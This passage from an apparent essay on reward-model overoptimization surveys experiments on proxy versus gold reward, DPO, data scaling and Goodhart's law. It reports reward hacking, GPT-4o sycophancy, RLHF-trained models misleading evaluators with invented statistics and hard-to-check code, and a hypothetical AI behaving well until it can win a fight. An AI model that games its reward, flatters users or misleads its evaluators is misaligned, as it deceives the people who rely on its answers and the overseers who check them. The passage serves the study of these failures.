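Lowering β has a large effect there because β appears in an exponent. In the illustrative example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Lambert similarly describes the measured curves for larger proxies as turning over later and more gently.

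The logarithmic trend in β cannot continue indefinitely, because β would eventually reach zero and the decline in gold reward would disappear. The trend covers a thousandfold range of reward-model sizes, but the largest reward model is half the size of the gold model, and the method is most likely to underestimate the damage at that end of the range. The trend therefore doesn't show that a sufficiently large reward model is safe to optimize without limit.

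The results for the amount of training data are rougher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size remained close to chance, and optimizing against them gained little. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the number of training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to get past the threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their unpublished findings and may be a quirk of the set-up.

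Beyond the threshold, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β didn't change as neatly as they did with proxy size. Gao and colleagues offered no explicit law for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later sought to provide one.

The researchers also suspected that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons might determine how well it stands up to optimization, regardless of whether that accuracy came from size or data. They found some weak evidence for this. If it holds, engineers could roughly estimate a reward model's robustness without having to optimize against it first.

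### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

People who worry about capable optimizers would expect a larger policy to find a reward model's flaws sooner, and Gao and colleagues expected something similar. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

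The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. It also moved a shorter distance in KL over the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" mentions one hypothesis, that a larger base policy imitates the human-written examples more accurately, so it starts with better answers but doesn't optimize any harder against the reward model.

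This is weak evidence against the claim of late onset, that trouble appears as systems become more capable. It is weak because it comes from two policies, one five times as large as the other, and neither could plan how to manipulate its reward. The researchers caution that their trends may not hold for models that can.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Lambert estimates from the published curves that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n sampling. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n, whereas each reinforcement-learning step starts from the previous step's policy. Without a KL penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to training time.

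Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when optimization is measured by proxy reward instead of KL, but they still differ. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak. Choosing between them based only on early training could therefore give the wrong answer.

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues added the penalty they had left out elsewhere. They tried several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

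The penalized runs settled at shorter distances from the base policy, but at any given distance their gold reward was the same as that of a run without a penalty. An engineer could have obtained the same quality by leaving out the penalty and stopping training earlier. The penalty still helps someone who doesn't know when to stop, but in this experiment it did not raise the best achievable quality.

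Unlike the gold reward, the proxy reward was higher in the penalized runs at the same distance, so the penalty widened the gap between the score that engineers can see and the quality of the answers. A reader of the paper pointed out that the two kinds of training must therefore have produced different policies, which the gold model happened to score equally. In reply, Gao and colleagues guessed that the difference arose because penalized runs need more steps to travel the same distance.

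They were also less confident in this result than in any other in the paper. It had recurred in other environments, but not under some other training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from its own recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the base policy. They did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. This one study is not enough to conclude that KL penalties are useless.

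### How far past the peak did the runs go?

A fall in gold reward from its peak means that optimization has lost some of its benefit, but the model is worse than before optimization only if the reward falls below that of the base policy. Gao and colleagues report that gold reward rises and later declines under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but they do not state in the text how much of the gain was lost with any proxy. Lambert, describing the curves, says that gold reward flattens and falls under best-of-n, while under reinforcement learning it turns down much more sharply for the small proxies.

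The longest best-of-n runs, at n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats of KL. In the fitted formula, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks. A proxy would thus have lost its whole gain by n = 60,000 only if the peak came at 2.5 nats or earlier, which corresponds to picking the best of about 32 answers. If the peak came at n = 100, about 56 percent of the peak gain would remain at n = 60,000, and if it came at n = 1,000, about 91 percent would remain. These percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured. By this calculation, even choosing the best of 60,000 answers would not erase the benefit of a moderately good proxy.

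Beyond the tested range, both formulas imply that the gold reward falls without limit. Gao and colleagues accept this implication and write that the β term leads, in the limit, to "an unbounded loss of utility". That cannot literally happen with best-of-n sampling, because it can only return answers the base policy might have written, and the number of possible answers of limited length is finite. As n increases, the average gold reward must eventually level off at the gold reward of whichever answers the proxy scores highest. The parabola doesn't show whether that level is poor or quite good.

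Reinforcement learning has more freedom, but its gold reward can't fall below that of the worst text the policy can write. The experiment supports a steady decline over the distances the researchers tested, but it doesn't establish whether the decline continues at the same rate, speeds up or soon stops beyond them.

### What the winning answers looked like

Yudkowsky's theory is also about how strange the winning answers are, which an average score can't show. The paper's appendix includes one example, a table of the answers that best-of-n chose at each n for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy had 12 million.

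| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole, drilled in rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
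| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as n increases, because the earlier answers stay in the pool. The gold reward jumps up and down, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. The answer with the highest proxy reward out of 30,000 is wrong, but it is a grammatical sentence about a real object, not an alien solution. It is less odd than the tornado answer, which had the highest proxy reward at a much lower n. A single riddle is weak evidence, though. When a reader asked how the answers change under harder optimization, Gao and colleagues replied that they hadn't done much analysis of that.

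The riddle also shows that the gold model can misjudge quality. It scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so by the experiment's own measure quality was higher at n = 30,000 than at n = 10. A human judge would almost certainly have preferred the answer at n = 10.

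## Does the same curve appear with other methods and with real people?

The 2022 experiment used one gold model, one family of language models and a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. If the rise and fall came from something peculiar to that setup, it should disappear when researchers change the setup. Two groups had seen a similar pattern before 2022, one of them with human judges.

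### Atari games and human-judged summaries

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the choices. In most runs the annotator was a program that chose between clips based on the game's score, so the score served as the gold reward.

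The reward model normally kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. To test the finished model, the researchers froze the one from their best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The predicted reward, the proxy, rose during training while the game score collapsed. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when feedback had stopped, since an annotator who is still giving feedback can mark down a loophole once the agent starts to use it. The decline appeared in three of nine games, and the published curves come from one training run per game, so the experiment shows that the decline can happen but not how regularly.

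The closer forerunner is the summarization project, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different penalties for drifting from the base policy. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the labelers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. The proxy was again the reward model's score, but people judged the quality, so the 2022 curve can't be purely a product of using a gold model.

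They also optimized against ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under their learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level. So a fixed formula can also produce the pattern, and in this comparison the better proxy allowed more optimization before quality declined.

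### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way of training on human comparisons that skips the reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. If a policy maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + a constant

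The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when you subtract one answer's reward from another's. An engineer can put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts the judges' choices. The policy serves as its own reward model, and its implicit reward is the proxy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong predictions with a different function. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each. They measured quality as the percentage of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

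With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose KL budget were at their best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse. The smallest models began to degrade almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so the drop isn't inevitable within the tested range.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling, a parabola in d (the square root of KL), has a shape that fitted about as well. The results support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

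The decline remained, and may even have become worse, when the researchers corrected for answer length, which DPO tends to increase. Among models of the same size, they also found no relationship between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. At least for these methods, this is evidence against the 2022 suspicion that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons might show how far a policy can be optimized against it before quality falls.

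A policy trained with DPO can overoptimize even though there is no reward model to exploit, partly because the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the base policy gave these two equal probability, any policy that keeps their probabilities equal minimizes DPO's loss. Giving each of them half the probability is therefore as good a solution as giving nearly all of it to the third answer, which appears in neither comparison.

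### How much data supports how much optimization?

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed the law for training data that the 2022 experiment lacked. They also repeated the gold-model method on newer models, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The gold model is about 17 times the size of the largest proxy and comes from a different family, so the two are less likely to share mistakes than the 2022 models were.

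The researchers had a Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They paired the answers and had the gold model label each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, which is about 8 nats by the usual formula.

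Their law comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of the pool is relevant. A policy must choose a relevant answer using only the results of M comparisons, and it can move at most K nats from a base policy that has no information about the rewards.

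The KL budget K limits how much better than average the chosen answers can be. For any positive number t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). That is a straight line in d, which accounts for the initial rise that the 2022 researchers measured.

The amount of comparison data also limits how much the policy can improve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is just the average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

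The lower of the two limits applies. Leaving out small constants, the result is

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min(K, log(pM)) )

A policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling. With M comparisons, an engineer can compare every pair among roughly √(2M) answers and choose the highest-ranked relevant one. The gap arises because log √M is half of log M.

The law implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and with a larger one it risks overoptimizing. The table shows this for three values of pM, the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt.

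| Relevant comparisons (pM) | KL budget (nats) | Equivalent best-of-n | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 270 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 4.3 |

Ten times as much data justifies choosing from ten times as many answers, but the ceiling rises by only 15 to 22 percent. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch, because p is a simplified measure of how well comparisons on some prompts inform choices on others, and an engineer can't look it up.

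The researchers recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n and checked how these peaks grew with M. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks for all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57 percent.

A curve in log M, without the square root, is harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0 percent of the variation, against 99.2 percent for the researchers' law. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. With enough noise that about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, the researchers' law explained about 95 to 96 percent, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The two curves are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles between 600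 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range they have nearly the same shape. The steeply diminishing returns to more data are much better established than the exact formula.

The law describes the height of the peak, but not whether quality falls or levels off afterwards. Aouad and colleagues write that performance beyond the budget "can plateau or degrade". In their mathematical model, the ceiling levels off once K passes log(pM). The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For such a proxy, a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, so further optimization can't reduce quality. A fall would therefore require a proxy that overrates some answers relative to its training evidence, which an actual neural network may well do.

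The experiment used best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting, which reweights existing answers in favor of those with high proxy scores. Neither method trains a policy, and the labels also came from a model. The researchers name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

### When approval is also a proxy

Gao and colleagues had deliberately left out a second gap, between what raters choose and what the designers want. Both early projects had run into it. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their program with human contractors, the contractors favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Agents trained on these choices got stuck repeating fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do.

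Before the summarization project, a similar effort had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. Those labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers carefully, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time. This remedy works when the researchers can judge the task well and have the time to do so.

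Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks that are harder to check. They separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether a human evaluator approved of it, and the reward used in training. The training reward is a proxy for approval, which is a proxy for correctness.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests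 supplied with each puzzle. The results of these tests agreed with the evaluators' verdicts about as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The last two columns of the table show their results before and after training.

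| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing convincing statistics and keeping their arguments consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program.

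The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. As a check, the researchers also trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

This experiment compared only two points, before and after training, so it doesn't trace a curve. Correctness also didn't fall, so the result isn't overoptimization in the strict sense. But a researcher who measured quality by the evaluators' approval would have recorded an improvement in all three cases. Human ratings of the 2020 summaries fell because a labeler can check a short summary against a short post. Where people can't see the damage, their approval may keep rising. The models in this experiment are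 old and small, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better, though a more capable model may also be harder to check.

### The GPT-4o update

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a similar problem, in a product with 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The reward from users' clicks is the clearest proxy among these changes, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

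Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by the same kind of clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A test that relies on the same signal as the training reward tends to share its errors. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update despite the expert testers' doubts, and later called that a mistake.

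In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what users want than a click on a single answer, but it is still a proxy, since people can stay satisfied for a long time with an adviser who flatters them.

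OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish measurements of quality at different strengths of optimization. Its accounts therefore don't show how much of the harm came from the clicks, or whether giving them less weight would have improved the model.

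## Why does true quality fall while the proxy keeps rising?

An imperfect proxy does not necessarily make true quality fall. If a reward model scored every answer exactly one point too high, it would still rank the answers perfectly, and best-of-n sampling against it could never systematically lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that the effect of a proxy's errors depends on how they relate to the answers that optimization favors. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as optimization grows stronger, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The fact that the reward model made mistakes therefore does not by itself explain the rise and fall that researchers measured in 2022.

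### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Such explanations usually use the terms from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Answer length can illustrate all four, because reward models easily learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

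A regressional effect occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus for length to an otherwise accurate score, and length is unrelated to quality among the base policy's answers. The top answers will then score highly partly because they are good and partly because they are long. They will still be better than average, but by less than their scores indicate.

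In an extremal effect, optimization pushes the proxy far outside the range where anyone observed how it relates to the goal. Suppose each extra hundred words adds a point of quality up to 400 words and removes a point after that, but the training data contain no answer longer than 300 words. The reward model learns that a hundred words are worth a point, so it scores a 600-word answer 6 when its true quality is 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the true relationship stayed the same and the model had learned only part of it. They separate it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as it would if a website cut off every answer at 500 words.

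Causal effects arise when someone changes the system instead of choosing among the states it already produces. Informative answers tend to be long because they contain more information, so the longest of several answers from the base policy will tend to be informative. But training the policy to write longer answers may only produce padding, because length doesn't make an answer good. Best-of-n sampling can only select among answers, whereas reinforcement learning can change how they are produced, so a proxy that works for one may fail for the other.

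*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on legal reasoning. The model's answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, so in this run the proxy rose while quality neither improved nor fell.

An adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. For example, a policy with the goal of getting a false claim past its judges might exploit their preference for length by burying the claim in a long answer. Manheim and Garrabrant also include agents that merely respond to an incentive, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. By that definition, any policy trained against a reward model might qualify. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively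 manipulates its proxy, and considered their own models too weak to do so.

### Why ordinary noise cannot reverse the gain

The regressional effect is the only one of the four with a simple exact formula. Let X be an answer's true reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, an answer with a given proxy reward has, on average, a true reward of

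E[X] + (proxy − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When both averages are zero, this becomes

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting X from the proxy, X + Z. That slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the error Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X). Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the error isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

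In the table, the true reward has variance 1. The last two columns show how fast each reward rises with d, the square root of the KL divergence, when exponential tilting reweights the base policy's answers. A normally distributed proxy reward with variance v then rises by √(2v) per unit of d.

| Variance of the error | Share of the proxy gain that is real | True gain when the proxy rises by 2 | Proxy gain per unit of d | True gain per unit of d |
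|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At a given d, a noisier reward model produces a larger proxy gain and a smaller true gain. With an error variance of 1, half of every proxy gain is true improvement, and that fraction stays constant however hard you optimize. Even with an error variance of 99, one percent of each proxy gain would be true improvement. The true reward in this model therefore rises linearly in d, more slowly than the proxy, and has no peak.

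The formula depends on independence and on the shape of the error. It no longer applies if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are fairly common.

### What α and β are supposed to mean

The gold reward in the 2022 experiment did fall, so errors of this simple kind cannot fully explain the result. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors violate the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect is at work. They expect the cause to be mainly extremal, with the policy drifting away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes reward hacking as a shift from the distribution of answers that people judged to the one that optimization creates.

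They interpret the coefficients in their formulas the same way, with R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The proxy reward and the α part of the gold reward both rise roughly linearly with d, but the α part has a lower slope. They take the difference in slope to be the amount of regressional Goodhart. In the table above, that difference would be 0.32 for an error variance of 0.25 and 1 for an error variance of 1. They attribute β, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal effects.

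The experiment showed that the gold reward falls, and the algebra shows that independent normal errors can't make it fall. The idea that unfamiliar answers cause the fall is a supposition, because the researchers didn't measure whether the reward model's errors grew as answers moved away from its training data. They found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, which they take as a sign of improving robustness. But β would also shrink if larger reward models made fewer mistakes about rare answers within the familiar range.

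The interpretation of α is also weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start of optimization. In the reinforcement-learning formula, it is the average gain per unit of distance at d = 1, so it depends on the unit. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats would move part of the β term into α without changing the models. A number that depends on this choice seems unlikely to cleanly measure one kind of error. A single value of α also fitted proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, although you would expect the small ones to be noisier.

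Their interpretation can be tested. If β reflects unfamiliar answers, collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model should reduce the loss from β without changing the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. The damage from frozen reward models in the Atari experiments is consistent with it, but not decisive, because new comparisons would also correct a mistake that had been there from the beginning.

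### A rare answer with a high score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of such a mistake small enough to calculate by hand. A model can give only three answers to a prompt. True quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The reward model gives this probability a weight of 0.6 and a spurious feature with no value to the user a weight of 0.4.

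| Answer | Probability at the start | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks accurate on ordinary samples. It scores the better answer higher in about 92 percent of pairs of different answers drawn from the base policy, because nearly all those pairs consist of A and B. It gets every pair containing C wrong, but such pairs are rare.

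Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy again gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward, so 1/λ measures the strength of optimization. When 1/λ = 20, the relative weights of A, B and C are 0.490, 0.030 and 0.030. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 89.2, 5.4 and 5.4 percent. The expected true quality is then 0.857, from 0.892 × 0.9 + 0.054 × 0.6 + 0.054 × 0.4. Gans gives the true quality only at the start and in the limit, and the rows between them follow from his formula.

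| Strength (1/λ) | KL (nats) | Probability of A / B / C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 89% / 5% / 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 77% / 0% / 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 31% / 0% / 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 3.91 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

True quality peaks at about 0.862, near 1/λ = 29, and ends far below its starting value. Mild optimization mostly moves probability from B to A, because B is common and scores badly. Each unit moved raises the proxy by 0.14 and true quality by 0.30. Once B has almost disappeared, further optimization can only move probability from A to C, which raises the proxy by just 0.02 per unit and lowers true quality by 0.50. Between 1/λ = 20 and the limit, the proxy rises by less than 0.03 while true quality loses more than half its value.

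Best-of-n sampling produces the same pattern. The answer chosen from four samples has an average quality of 0.84, while the answer chosen from 64 averages 0.54, because 64 samples usually include at least one C.

The reward model's scores stayed the same throughout. It overrated C from the beginning, and the error was harmless only while C was rare. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closest to an extremal effect, since the relationship between proxy and quality reverses at the top of the proxy's range. But it doesn't require answers that the base policy never wrote, although the usual explanations about unfamiliar territory suggest that it does.

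### Why the fall begins at a turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true quality peaks and then falls. You can follow the argument by imagining someone walking across a room.

The walker starts in the center of the square room, which has sides of 10 meters. The proxy reward gives 2 points for each meter east and 1 point for each meter north. The true reward gives 1 point for each meter east but subtracts 1 point for each meter north. The walker follows the proxy's steepest direction, which is 2 meters east for every meter north. After going 5 meters east and 2.5 meters north, she reaches the east wall with a proxy gain of 12.5 and a true gain of 2.5. She can still gain proxy points by walking north along the wall. When she reaches the corner, her proxy gain is 15 and her true gain is back to zero.

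Suppose a walker follows a proxy reward that increases to the north and east, while the true reward increases to the east but decreases to the north. At first she moves northeast, and the true reward rises despite the proxy's error about north, because she gains more by going east than she loses by going north. When a wall stops her from going any farther east, she continues north, so the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls.

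In the mathematical version, each point in the room is a policy, and its coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The room may have thousands of dimensions. Its walls are flat because no action can be taken a negative number of times, and its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given situation. Any reward that adds up over actions has a constant slope across the room, like the points for walking east and north.

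Karwowski and colleagues show that if the two slopes point less than 90 degrees apart and the walk starts away from the walls, the first straight stretch always increases the true reward. In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees. The path bends each time it hits a wall, and after a bend the true reward may start to fall. A fall is more likely when the proxy and the true reward point in very different directions, or when the path hits the wall nearly head-on. They also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks at each bend, so the path hits later walls more nearly head-on and a fall becomes more likely as optimization continues.

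The three-answer example has the same structure. The possible policies form a triangle with an answer at each corner. The policy moves mainly towards A until B has almost no probability left, then turns along the side that leads to C. The turn is gradual because exponential tilting depends on the starting probabilities and doesn't follow the steepest straight line. In the earlier hospital example, the budget is the constraint. With idle money, the manager could pay for more operations without hurting anyone, and the harm would begin only when further operations required cuts to nursing.

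To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues simulated small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a language model would overoptimize. None of the worlds involved language or a learned reward model. They expect real training to roughly follow the steepest path, but they did not test this on large networks.

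### Which mechanism is edge instantiation?

Extremal Goodhart is the closest match to edge instantiation, though Manheim and Garrabrant don't mention it. Both ideas warn that good behavior in a proxy's ordinary range is a poor guide to what happens at its highest values. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger, because he expects the maximum of most goals to be strange and most simple repairs to fail, whereas an extremal effect can occur in one badly fitted reward model.

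The room shows that an extreme solution isn't bad merely because it is extreme. Any reward that adds up over actions, including the true reward, reaches its maximum in at least one corner of the room, so perfectly optimizing what people want could also end at an edge. Value is lost when the proxy and the true reward are highest at different corners, and the size of the loss depends on how low the true reward is at the proxy's corner. This step of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that human values are complex.

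In its simple form, regressional Goodhart makes true quality improve less than the proxy predicts, but the optimized answers are still better than the base policy's. This is different from edge instantiation, so if the α term measures this effect, it has little to do with that problem.

Optimizers often reach extreme solutions by intervening to change the proxy. An AI that wires people's faces into permanent smiles has changed the measurement but not the happiness that smiles used to indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. A small intervention of the same kind, such as padding an answer, may only waste a reader's time. It becomes edge instantiation when an optimizer carries it to an extreme and uses up other things that people value.

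Adversarial Goodhart is a separate danger. An example is Yudkowsky's 2003 suggestion that an AI might behave well until it could win a fight. The agent in the cauldron story, by contrast, isn't trying to defeat anyone. The models in the 2022 experiment were too weak to manipulate their rewards, so their smooth curves are poor evidence about this danger.

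## When does strong optimization end in catastrophe and not in a modest loss?

Gold reward that has started to fall may level off just below its peak, or it may keep falling until the policy does serious damage. The 2022 runs stopped too early to show which happens. Theorists have instead assumed a particular flaw in the proxy and worked out where maximizing it leads. Depending on the flaw, the true reward grows forever, returns to its starting value, or falls without limit.

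### Goods that the proxy leaves out

Russell remarked that an optimizer often pushes variables left out of its objective to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy reward that rises with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the others. The attributes share limited resources, so they can't all increase without limit, and each has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

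If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could take a little more from that attribute, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and raise its score. This proves that any such final state is extreme in the model, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an extreme state need not be worse than the alternatives.

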